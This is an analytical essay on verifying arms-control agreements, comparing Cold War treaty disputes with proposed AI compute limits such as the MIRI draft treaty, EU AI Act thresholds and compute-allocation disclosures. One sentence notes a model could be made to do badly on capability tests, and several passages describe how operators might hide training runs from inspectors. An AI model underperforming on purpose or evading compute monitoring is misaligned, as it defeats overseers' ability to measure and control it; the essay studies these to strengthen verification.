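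Space technology developed in the opposite direction. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armies and businesses had come to depend on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In the first, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not find a way to prove it was harmless.

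The Soviet Union had also caught up in nuclear forces by the 1970s, which made limits on missiles more attractive. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge such influences and caution that treaties imposed on a defeated country, such as Germany in 1919, provide little evidence about the effect of technology.

Their study is also limited as a guide to disputes under existing treaties. They rate air defence as easy to distinguish from civilian technology, and write that the argument over Krasnoyarsk had nothing to do with doubt about whether the radar was military. This is correct, but the ABM Treaty allowed some military radars and banned others, and the parties argued over that distinction for three decades. A high rating may help predict that governments will sign an agreement without predicting that they will agree on what it covers.

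The same distinction matters for AI. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone because its differences from civilian AI would be inside the software and AI would be used almost everywhere. They suggest limiting what states do with such technology instead of what they possess, although a violation would then be discovered only after the damage was done. But a treaty could also limit the computation used in training for any purpose, military or civilian, and their rating does not directly show how hard that limit would be to monitor.

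### False alarms when cheating is rare

In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitors may miss cheating but never accuse an honest state. Real monitors make both mistakes, and when cheating is rare, most alarms can be false. This could happen with the AI system proposed for checking biological research.

Suppose a country has 200 sites and cheats at 2 of them. A monitor flags 90 per cent of cheating sites and 5 per cent of honest ones. On average it flags 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 cheating sites and 0.05 × 198 = 9.9 honest ones. Of these roughly 12 flags, about 15 per cent are correct.

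The total number of flags doesn't help much either. If the country was honest at all 200 sites, the monitor would flag 10 on average. If errors at different sites are independent, it would flag 12 or more about 30 per cent of the time when the country was honest and about 51 per cent when it was cheating at two sites.

A second check of the flagged sites, with the same error rates, would raise the share of correct flags to about 77 per cent, but only if its errors are independent of the first check's. A site with an innocent reason for using a lot of electricity will look suspicious every time someone measures its use. Visiting the site or examining its records would be more useful than measuring again, though a visit may bring back the problem of secrecy.

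This arithmetic explains how a sincere government can accuse an honest one, as the managerial school would expect. It also helps a government that wants a pretext, because even a fully compliant country, if it is large, will have several sites that look suspicious. If every flag brought an automatic penalty, about 85 per cent of the penalties would fall on honest sites.

### Testing the explanations against the cases

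| Dispute | Type of ambiguity | Relations | Remedy tried | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-5 radar, 1973–78 | Purpose of tracking missiles | Fairly good | Private query, agreed statement | Activity stopped |
| Soviet test yields, 1974–90 | Measurement error | Poor, then improving | Joint experiment | Treaty entered into force |
| Krasnoyarsk, 1983–89 | False account of purpose | Poor, then improving | Query, public charge, visit | Soviet Union admitted the breach |
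| Thule and Fylingdales, 1983–90 | Whether modernisation was deployment | Poor, then improving | Proposed trade, visits | No agreed ruling |
| Theatre defences, 1993–2002 | No line between missile types | Mixed | Agreed statements | Statements never took effect |
| American biodefence projects, 2001 | Intent and the word "designed" | Good with allies | No formal challenge | Allies stayed quiet |
| Ukrainian laboratories, 2022 | Intent | War | Formal meeting, Security Council | No finding |
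| RS-26, 2011–18 | Range with an operational payload | Worsening | Coverage by New START | Russia shelved the missile |
| 9M729 missile, 2008–19 | Separate tests from two launchers | Worsening | Private talks, public display | United States left the treaty |

Ambiguity explains the disputes over the SA-5 radar, the American warning radars and theatre defences well, because in each case the parties lacked an agreed rule for something they could observe. The argument over test yields began with a real measurement error, but the American government was slow to correct it, and its critics had reason to suspect that politics was prolonging the dispute.

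Russia's charge about Ukrainian laboratories is the clearest example of a pretext, because Russia made the charge when it needed to justify an invasion. Better wording in the Biological Weapons Convention would probably not have prevented it.

The strongest cases for the enforcement school are Krasnoyarsk and the 9M729, where the Soviet and Russian governments gave false or incomplete accounts of what they had built. Pressure worked on Krasnoyarsk but not on the 9M729. One possible reason is that Soviet leaders in 1989 wanted further agreements with the United States, while Russia in 2019 may have valued the missile more than the treaty. The RS-26 is harder to classify, because Russia may have exploited a clear rule without breaking it.

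The American biodefence projects show that ambiguity does not always lead to a formal dispute. A secret copy of a germ bomblet was at least as ambiguous as most of the objects in the table. Friendly governments still kept their objections private, partly because of the attacks of 11 September, though they might have been less patient with a rival.

Remedies mostly worked when relations were fairly good or improving. Perhaps governments settle ambiguities once they trust each other. Vaynman instead argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that rivals become more willing to sign agreements with strict monitoring when political change makes them less certain of each other's hostility. In September 1987 Reagan's advisers were still debating whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate, and the INF Treaty, with its extensive inspections, followed three months later. Uncertainty about Soviet intentions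 may therefore have helped as much as trust. Successful remedies can also improve relations, so the table cannot show whether better relations made the remedies work or resulted from them.

### Selection bias

The table includes only disputes under treaties that governments chose to sign. Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which is few for three centuries of rivalry. If governments avoided agreements on the most ambiguous technologies, as Vaynman and Volpe believe, the treaties they did sign make ambiguity look easier to manage than it is.

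It also leaves out violations that nobody noticed or reported. Downs and colleagues cite the historian Robert Kaufman's view that the United States failed to detect most Japanese breaches of the naval treaty, and that domestic politics discouraged a response to some it knew about. If such cases are common, relying on the famous disputes leads us to overestimate the share of accusations that rest on misunderstanding.

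Ambiguities that caused no dispute are missing too. Before it built the Krasnoyarsk radar, the Soviet Union built warning radars as far as 400 kilometres inside its borders, arguably too far inland for the ABM Treaty's location rule. Chayes and Chayes report that the United States did not react, and that some observers thought its silence encouraged the Soviet Union to build Krasnoyarsk even farther inland. Without a count of such cases, nobody can calculate how often ambiguity leads to an accusation.

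Evidence about motives is also uneven. Internal Soviet papers show that officials knew the Krasnoyarsk radar broke the treaty. No comparable Russian papers are public for the 9M729 or the Ukrainian laboratories, which makes a pretext in the 2020s harder for historians to prove than the cover story of the 1980s.

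## Training and inference on the same chips, 2023–2026

An agreement that limited AI training but allowed inference would have to cover chips that can do both. Most proposals state the limit as a number of operations, which avoids arguments about what a developer intends. But governments could still disagree about how many operations the chips had performed and which of them counted as training.

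### Why proposals limit training compute

In October 2023 President Biden ordered American developers to report models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, though President Trump later revoked the order. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, has a lower threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the law presumes that any model above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is at least as capable as the most advanced models. Developers of such models must notify the Commission and assess the models' risks, but the law does not forbid the training.

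*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) explains the appeal of using training compute as a measure. More training compute has generally produced more capable models. A developer can estimate the total before training begins, and outsiders may be able to check it without seeing the model. Large totals are also expensive, so small developers fall below the threshold. Outside experts wrote the study for the Commission's research centre, and it does not represent the Commission's position.

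A limit on a model's ability would be more direct than a limit on compute, but nobody can test a model before it exists, and a developer could make a model do badly on the tests. A limit on spending would need constant revision, because the price of a FLOP falls by about a quarter each year. Governments would also have to agree on which costs to include, such as salaries and failed experiments.

### The MIRI draft of November 2025

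The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, argues that AI far more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty's rules depend on the size of a training run.

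| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors, monitoring |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Banned |

Post-training is any training that follows a model's initial training, which is called pre-training. For a run in the monitored range, the developer would have to show officials all its code and data and use only approved techniques. The coalition's technical body could allow larger runs for uses it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

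Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but they chose to limit compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They cite the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests as a precedent and argue that numerical caps prevent disputes over qualitative wording. The nuclear limit did prevent such disputes, but the United States and the Soviet Union still argued for years about the size of the explosions.

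The ban would begin below the level that leading developers had already reached. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10<sup>24</sup>. People could keep running these models, since developers had released many of them for anyone to download. The cap on post-training would stop people from improving them with large amounts of further training.

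Scher and colleagues set the limit low partly because they expect algorithms to improve. If past trends continue, developers will need about a third as many operations each year as the year before to reach a given level of ability. After three years, 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would achieve what took 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> at the start. The draft therefore restricts some research as well as training.

To make the limits enforceable, the draft requires any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s to be in a monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or twice as many in a less precise 8-bit format. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their maximum 8-bit speed, they would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. The owner of a small unmonitored cluster could therefore train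 small models freely, but a banned run would be very slow.

Article VII of the draft covers the use of chips at monitored sites. Inspectors could work there continuously, install cameras, measure power and network traffic, and re-run some of the operators' declared jobs. If these methods could not give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. Military and intelligence sites could have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors, though other governments might find this unfair.

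The technical body could also limit how fast the chips exchange data, calculate or read their memory. The aim is to let the chips serve users while making large-scale training impractical. The Soviet Union's proposal to fit baffles to the Krasnoyarsk radar relied on a similar physical limit.

### What a monitor could observe

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews ways to check that known chips are not doing large training runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares monitoring built into chips, devices that inspectors could attach to them, and evidence from staff. The table gives a rough judgment of each kind of technical evidence in light of these studies.

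| Evidence | How well it separates training from inference | What else it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | Poorly, but it sets a maximum for total computation | A country's computing capacity, including at military sites |
| Power use | Poorly if a government disguises its work | When a site is busy |
| Traffic between chips | Well for ordinary large-scale training | Little from volume, but potentially weights and data from content |
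| Chip memory | Well, if the monitoring device is secure | Weights, code and users' data |
| Activity logs | Well, if they are accurate | Customers and projects |
| Re-running sampled jobs | Well, if the declared jobs include all the work | Code, data and weights |

Inspectors can count chips with existing methods and use cameras to check that none leave. At a large site, though, knowing the number of chips does little to rule out a banned training run. Ten thousand H100s running 16-bit operations at 40 per cent of full speed would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about three days. Even if the operator could account for 99 per cent of the chips' time over a year, the remaining 1 per cent would be more than three and a half days, enough for a banned run. A site with 100,000 chips would need only about seven hours.

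Scher and Thiergart call the necessary bookkeeping "compute accounting". The operator declares what its chips did, inspectors verify as much as they can, and the operator must then show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation. The low limits in the MIRI draft make this harder, because a smaller gap in the records could hide a banned run. A limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would allow a gap 100 times larger.

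Power readings are cheap to collect and reveal few secrets. Scher and Thiergart nevertheless doubt that inspectors could reliably use them to identify training if a well-resourced government tried to disguise it. The readings would be more useful if inspectors first had temporary access to the operator's code and could learn what its ordinary jobs looked like. Baker and colleagues suggest using power meters to estimate a site's total computation and comparing the result with the declared jobs. Inspectors would not have to identify training from the power readings, but they would need an accurate estimate of how much computation the site had performed per unit of electricity.

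Traffic between chips distinguishes training from inference more clearly. In ordinary large-scale training, groups of chips work on different examples and repeatedly combine their proposed changes to the model's weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, one full set of changes is 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. During inference, a group of chips generating 100,000 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one) would send out only 0.4 megabytes a second, at four bytes per token. At that rate, sending a single set of changes would take almost six days.

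Scher and Thiergart consider bandwidth limits especially promising. They give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else. Chatbots could run normally on such a group of chips, but training one model across many groups would be inefficient. Inspectors would need physical access to install and monitor the limits, but would not have to see any code.

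Limiting bandwidth between groups of chips does not stop a single group from training a model. At 40 per cent of full speed, 128 H100s would need about seven and a half months to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but only 23 days to reach the draft's post-training cap of 10<sup>23</sup>. Inspectors would need smaller groups or additional evidence to enforce that cap. Better algorithms may also reduce the traffic that training requires. Scher and colleagues describe the difference in bandwidth as a feature of "the algorithms of 2025".

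In many doubtful cases, the contents of a chip's memory could show whether it is being used for training or inference. During training, chips usually have to store the weights, proposed changes to them and other working figures. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip, save snapshots of its memory and compare them with the declared job. In 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. But a snapshot may contain the weights, which are often a developer's most valuable secret, so both governments would have to trust the device not to leak them.

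Cloud companies already log what hardware each customer uses, for billing and maintenance. Erben and colleagues point out that long use of tens of thousands of chips on a fast network would be evidence of a large training run. But logs raise a similar problem of trust, because a government could falsify those of a company it controlled. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that the chips themselves keep logs for inspectors to check. Baker and colleagues think monitoring inside chips could give the clearest view of their use, but it also poses severe security problems, and operators might have to replace older chips.

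Inspectors could test the logs by re-running a random sample of jobs. If an operator's declared work were divided into equal segments, 300 of them false, and inspectors re-ran 1 per cent of all segments, they would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>) of picking at least one false segment. A small sample can therefore deter large-scale lying if re-runs reliably expose false entries. The same job can produce slightly different results each time, so inspectors would have to agree in advance how closely results must match.

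To re-run a job, someone needs the code, the data and often the weights. Scher and Thiergart would use a data centre that both sides trusted, but call this "a tall order". In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report of July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose that governments build and secure such a centre together. Operators would first hand over cryptographic commitments, which are short strings, each calculated from a file. If an operator later supplied the file for a test inside the shared centre, the string would show whether anyone had changed it. Inspectors would receive only the test result.

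If this system worked, it would reduce the conflict that Coe and Vaynman identified between detecting violations and exposing secrets. Harack and colleagues conclude that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computation in 2025, but could probably do so after five years of serious effort. They expect separate monitoring devices, which might take only several months of focused work, to be ready before new features inside chips. Baker and colleagues find plausible answers to every technical problem they identified, but warn that a government could probably get around the technical methods until engineers make substantial progress.

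People who work at a site can supply evidence that instruments miss, because they may know why a job was running. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, and governments can collect intelligence without the other side's permission. Baker and colleagues are unsure how effective this evidence would be, since it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

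### How inference became part of training

Even an accurate record of what every chip did might not settle a dispute, because developers increasingly run models to train them. In reinforcement learning, the chips do inference while a model attempts a task many times. A person or program then scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely.

The share of compute used to generate attempts depends on what fraction of them the developer trains on. By a common approximation, running a model takes two operations per weight for each token, and training it on that token takes six. If the developer trained the model on every attempt, generation would take a quarter of the operations. If it trained on only one attempt in ten, generation would take 20 operations per weight for every 6 used in training, and its share would rise to 77 per cent. These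 figures leave out the compute used to score the attempts.

The share can be even higher. AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that it used about 5.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP to generate each move and only 10<sup>11</sup> to learn from it, so more than 99 per cent of this computation went to generating moves.

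Language models originally relied much less on this method. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of post-training for Meta's Llama 3, in which the model learned from example answers, took about 1 per cent as much compute as its pre-training. Post-training, mainly to improve reasoning, took roughly 20 per cent of the training compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Erben and colleagues say they would probably not have expected this change a year earlier. They had no comparable details from other leading developers, so the DeepSeek figure may not be typical.

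A monitor could not use a bandwidth limit to identify the attempts as training, because a model practising mathematics sends out text just as it does when it helps a student. The difference is what the developer does with the text afterwards. If a company later trains a new model on its chatbot's best answers to customers, a monitor could not have known this when the chatbot wrote them, and an inspector looking at a fermenter has a similar difficulty.

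Developers can also use one model to write synthetic data, such as practice problems, explanations or conversations, for training another. Months may pass before anyone trains a model on this data, and several developers may use the same collection. An inspector who found a large amount of inference at a site would therefore need to know where the output went, which could be another company or country.

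### One model counted four ways

Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for a model's initial training and 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> to generate attempts for reinforcement learning. It keeps one attempt in thirty, so by the same approximation it needs another 0.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> to train the model on the kept attempts. Excluding the compute for generating attempts, the total is 8.5 × 10<sup>23</sup>, which the MIRI draft would permit with approval. Including it raises the total to 1.35 × 10<sup>24</sup>, above the draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup>.

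The draft's definition of a training run probably includes the attempts. It covers "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", meaning its weights, and expressly includes reinforcement learning and repeated self-play. A developer could reply that writing an attempt changes no weights, and that only the later adjustment is training. The drafters left many details to technical annexes that governments would have to negotiate.

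The result also depends on whether the two stages form one training run. The draft defines pre-training and post-training as separate runs, which suggests that they should be counted separately. But the separate post-training cap of 10<sup>23</sup> appears to apply to every model under Article IV, while the drafters meant it for models that existed before the agreement, according to their notes. The table assumes that the developer began training its model after the agreement took effect.

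| Reading of the draft | Compute compared with the limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts excluded, stages added | 8.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> in total | Permitted with approval |
| Attempts included, stages added | 1.35 × 10<sup>24</sup> in total | Banned |
| Attempts included, stages separate, cap covers all models | 5.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> of post-training | Banned |
| Attempts included, stages separate, cap covers only older models | 8 × 10<sup>23</sup>, then 5.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Permitted with approval |

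Better monitoring would not resolve this disagreement, because both governments could accept the same logs and still reach opposite conclusions, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over the modernised radars at Thule and Fylingdales.

### What the European rules count

The European Union has already had to define training compute in more detail, because its law refers to the "cumulative amount of computation used for training". Erben and colleagues propose counting a computation toward the total if it directly changes the finished model's weights or produces training material that depends on the model's current state.

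Under this test, the attempts in reinforcement learning count towards the hypothetical developer's total, because they come from the model at a particular stage of its development and would be less useful for training a different model. The total would therefore be 1.35 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Erben and colleagues would exempt minor operations from detailed tracking if together they made up less than 20 per cent of the total, but the attempts make up 37 per cent.

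They would exclude synthetic data that other developers could reuse, even if producing it took a great deal of computation. They compare it to human-written text and note that auditors would struggle to identify it in a large collection or work out which model had produced it. Developers may also generate 100 answers to keep one, so the computation needed for a useful example can vary enormously. These are good practical reasons, but the exclusion creates an awkward boundary. If the hypothetical developer spent the same 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP on a reusable collection of solved problems, the counted total would fall below 10<sup>24</sup>, although the finished model might be just as capable.

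PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines count the generation of synthetic data toward training compute. The AI Act's introductory text supports this reading, since it lists synthetic data among the methods that improve a model before release. The European Commission (2025) explains in an annex to the guidelines what developers should estimate and how.

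Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, raises a related problem. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the guidelines add the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's total. If the larger model took 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and the smaller one another 10<sup>23</sup>, the total would be 5.1 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Erben and colleagues would count only the compute used to run the larger model as a teacher, as long as its weights did not change. The MIRI draft's definition of a training run does not mention distillation or synthetic data.

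Number formats could also cause disagreement. Erben and colleagues would count every operation equally, because two models with the same total differ little in ability whether their developers used 16-bit or 32-bit numbers. The MIRI draft uses the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. If one 32-bit operation counted as two 16-bit ones, a 32-bit run of 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations would exceed the draft's limit, but would fall under the same limit if counted by Erben and colleagues' method.

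Developers can estimate the total computation used in training from the chips they used and how long those chips ran, or by multiplying six by the number of weights and the number of tokens in the training data. Erben and colleagues compared the two estimates in 23 cases and found an average difference of a factor of about 1.4. They recommend reporting both, partly because a large gap could reveal an error or a false declaration.

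They also recommend averaging the two figures, but the main text of their study specifies the geometric mean, while an annex specifies the harmonic mean. If one method gives 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and the other gives twice as much, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10<sup>24</sup> and the harmonic mean is 9.6 × 10<sup>23</sup>. Under a ban at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the run would be illegal by the geometric mean and legal by the harmonic mean.

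Such differences matter less in Europe because the threshold there only helps regulators choose which models to examine. The Commission can also designate a model as posing "systemic risk" when its training compute is below the threshold, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no such risk. Erben and colleagues accept errors of around 20 per cent because the two estimation methods leave about that much uncertainty even after averaging, and because the thresholds differ by factors of ten. The same errors would be much more serious under a ban, since a training run just above the threshold would be a violation.

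The purpose of the European threshold also explains why Erben and colleagues exclude abandoned experiments, which do not contribute to the model that reaches the market. The MIRI draft applies to training itself, so a run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would violate it even if the developer deleted the resulting model.

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, but the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means, a power that the Cold War consultative commissions lacked.

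### Greater ability without new training

Since 2024, developers have also improved models' answers by letting them reason for longer. A model may work through many steps, or produce several answers and choose the best. Using 100 times as many tokens on a problem takes about 100 times as much computation, but doesn't change the amount of computation used to train the model.

Erben and colleagues leave this extra computation out of training thresholds because it usually happens after the developer has finished the model, but they would count it if it were part of training. This distinction is reasonable for measuring training, but it makes a training total a less reliable guide to what a model can do. A smaller model with enough time to reason may match a larger one that answers immediately.

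Scher and colleagues acknowledge that longer reasoning may weaken their plan. They thought the draft would probably be enough if governments adopted it soon. In August 2025 they did not think it was obvious that existing models could contribute much to creating superintelligence through inference alone. Models have become much more capable since then, so that assumption is weaker. If an existing model could cause a catastrophe, a limit on new training would come too late, and governments would also have to control inference.

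Inference would be harder to police than training. Monitors can check for a new model by looking for large amounts of training, but to check for dangerous use they have to know what a model is working on. AI companies already scan some user requests for signs of misuse, such as attempts to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues are unsure how comprehensive this scanning is. Sharing the results with a foreign government would also reveal far more than a chip count or a power measurement.

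MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter guide to Scher and Thiergart's study published in March 2026, notes that most chips that run AI models can also train them. Some companies sell chips designed mainly for inference. These would probably be inefficient for initial training, but a determined government might still find a way to train on them. MIRI therefore proposes chips designed to prevent training. Governments could then allow inference at more sites with less inspection, but such chips would still let a model reason for longer or generate material for training elsewhere.

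## Permitted research and frontier development, 2025–2026

Even if monitors could count every operation in every training run, developers could still build more capable models by finding better algorithms. Some proposals therefore restrict research as well as training, or cap the share of a company's compute that research may use. These rules require someone to distinguish work that makes AI more capable from work that makes it safer or better understood, although one experiment may do both. Biodefence is the closest precedent, because a laboratory that studies a germ may learn both how to stop it and how to use it as a weapon.

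### Why limits on training leave research free

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they include restrictions in the MIRI draft partly because algorithms have been improving about threefold a year. If that continued, the draft's limit on unmonitored clusters would have to shrink from 16 H100s to about five after one year and less than one after three to hold ability constant. Inspectors would eventually have to watch home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable even if possible.

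Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Governments might have little warning of another such invention. A completely different way of building AI might need so little compute that monitoring chips would no longer help.

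The trend might slow under a treaty, because it comes from years when researchers could test ideas in ever larger training runs. But small experiments can produce important results. The largest model in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer took about 2.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP to train, less than 1/400 of the monitoring threshold in the MIRI draft.

Research can also make a rule about training outdated. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act, before distillation, synthetic data and reasoning training became so important.

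Delaying training while research continues creates a further problem, which Lifland (2026) calls a "software overhang" in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. Improvements accumulate unused, and models then advance suddenly when training resumes. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year during a two-year delay, the first new run would achieve what had previously taken nine times as much compute. Rivals could also steal the unused ideas during the delay.

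### The MIRI draft's research articles

Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts "only research that would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification of compliance". ASI is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The article lists four kinds of restricted research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would "significantly increase" its capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the compute it needs
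- methods for training AI across scattered, unmonitored sites or for evading the compute limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain unrestricted if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". A Research Controls division would classify restricted work as either controlled, which governments must monitor, or prohibited, which they must stop. Governments could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. The division would also change the boundaries when necessary and answer researchers' questions about them.

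The rules on chip design are easier to apply than the rule on training methods, because engineers can measure a chip's speed and electricity use, while the rule on training methods depends on words such as "dramatically". Twelve discoveries might each make training only 10 per cent more efficient. None would be dramatic, but together they would make training about three times as efficient, which equals a year of the steady progress that the drafters wanted to stop. In their notes, the drafters write that the prohibition must cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train". An accuser could cite those notes against a government that relied on the article's wording to defend a 10 per cent improvement.

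The exemption for applications has a similar weakness. A drug company might find a way to train a chemistry model on half as much data, and the same method might work for general-purpose models, even if the company's researchers had only medicines in mind.

Article IX, on verification, would have each government create an agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punish violations and receive reports of accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The draft's examples of high-risk organisations include "projects difficult to distinguish from restricted research", so the drafters expected some ambiguity.

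They think such monitoring is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Interviews could reveal a hidden project, since many of these people know one another's work. Interviews would be less useful if everyone agreed on what a team had done but disagreed about whether it advanced general capabilities.

The draft allows medium-sized training runs with approval, and these would give inspectors better evidence. Developers could use only approved methods in those runs, so an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest that someone had done restricted research. Inspectors would compare methods against a list instead of judging the purpose of the research, but this works only if the developer uses the new algorithm where inspectors can see it.

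The drafters cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a legal precedent. The act made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private citizen discovered it. The drafters acknowledge that US courts have never settled whether this is constitutional.

### Reporting how companies use compute

A different approach would leave research legal but limit the compute it receives. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the idea. Supporters call this "pacing". *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) warned that nobody knew what the word meant in practice, so opponents would misrepresent what its supporters wanted.

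On 17 November, Dean and Larsen (2026) set out a detailed plan for "verified compute allocation disclosures" in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would regularly publish how they use their compute, and outside auditors would check the figures. Dean and Larsen designed the disclosures for companies, but a treaty would need much the same information.

The company would first log every workload in a database. Each entry would record the chip-hours used, the type of chip and who ran the job. Entries for research would also include the code, the data, and links to any other jobs or AI agents the work started. Entries for customer use would show whether the output was later used for training, and would usually include a transcript unless the company had promised not to keep that customer's conversations.

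The company would then convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100 hours. The conversion ratio can change the result. Suppose customers use 1,000 hours on old chips and researchers use 100 hours on new ones. If one new chip counts as two old ones, research accounts for 17 per cent of the total, but if it counts as three, research accounts for 23 per cent. Dean and Larsen therefore propose that companies publish their conversion ratios.

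People and AI systems would next classify each workload by whether it improves capabilities. A model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning would start out as internal inference, but would count as capabilities work if they helped train a more capable model. The company would also estimate how much of its compute was idle.

The table gives Dean and Larsen's example of such a disclosure, alongside an example in which the company has moved compute away from capabilities research.

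| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer use that feeds training counts towards the capabilities total, which therefore falls from 66 to 20 per cent. Larsen and Dean suggest a cap of 15 per cent in a version of the proposal on the blog of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. They roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI. They would use the year to prepare something more durable, such as the MIRI agreement.

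Companies would publish a disclosure perhaps every two weeks. Each would include an estimate of its own error and short descriptions of, for example, 30 projects that the company had classed as unrelated to capabilities. The company would choose these projects at random, with larger ones more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute in that category were misclassed, 30 independent draws would include at least one misclassed project about 96 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup>), though readers would still have to recognise the mistake from the description.

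An outside auditor would then check the disclosure. Lifland describes two ways a company could deceive the auditor. It could misstate what its visible chips are doing, or it could use compute that the auditor does not know about, for instance by doing its research on another company's models. If a company with 100,000 H100s falsely declared 7 per cent of them idle, those 7,000 chips could complete a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in less than two days at half their maximum 8-bit speed.

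### When does safety work count as capabilities work?

Dean and Larsen admit that "it's hard to give a crisp definition" of capabilities compute, so they define it broadly to include all work with "any positive capabilities effects", even if the work also improves safety. They think the exact line matters little as long as a company cannot get large capability gains from work that falls outside the definition.

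The rule prevents a company from excusing capabilities research by pointing to a safety benefit. It is also based on effects, which an auditor can investigate more easily than motives. However, the proposal describes other research as having "minimal" side effects on capabilities, rather than none. Three hypothetical projects show how much depends on the wording.

Suppose a company builds a set of tests to find out whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. If managers use the scores only to decide whether to release the model, the tests belong with other research. If engineers use scores from the same tests to choose between two training methods, the tests help make the next model more capable. The chips run the same computations in both cases, so an auditor would have to find out who used the scores and what they decided.

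An interpretability tool built to help researchers understand how a model reaches its answers might also show which training examples do not improve the model, so that engineers can drop them and train faster. Under the broad rule, the tool would then count as capabilities work, whatever its inventors intended. They might discover the benefit only months after the company had published its figures. If the company had declared 18 per cent for capabilities under a 20 per cent cap, and had spent another 3 per cent on the tool, reclassifying the tool would raise the total to 21 per cent and put the company over the cap, even though its logs contained no false entries.

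A safety method can also make a model more useful. A model that flags questions it cannot answer is safer, and customers can trust it with more work. The broad rule would probably count such a method as capabilities work, so it would compete with ordinary capabilities research for the capped compute. The rule would therefore leave less compute for the safety methods that companies have the most commercial reason to adopt.

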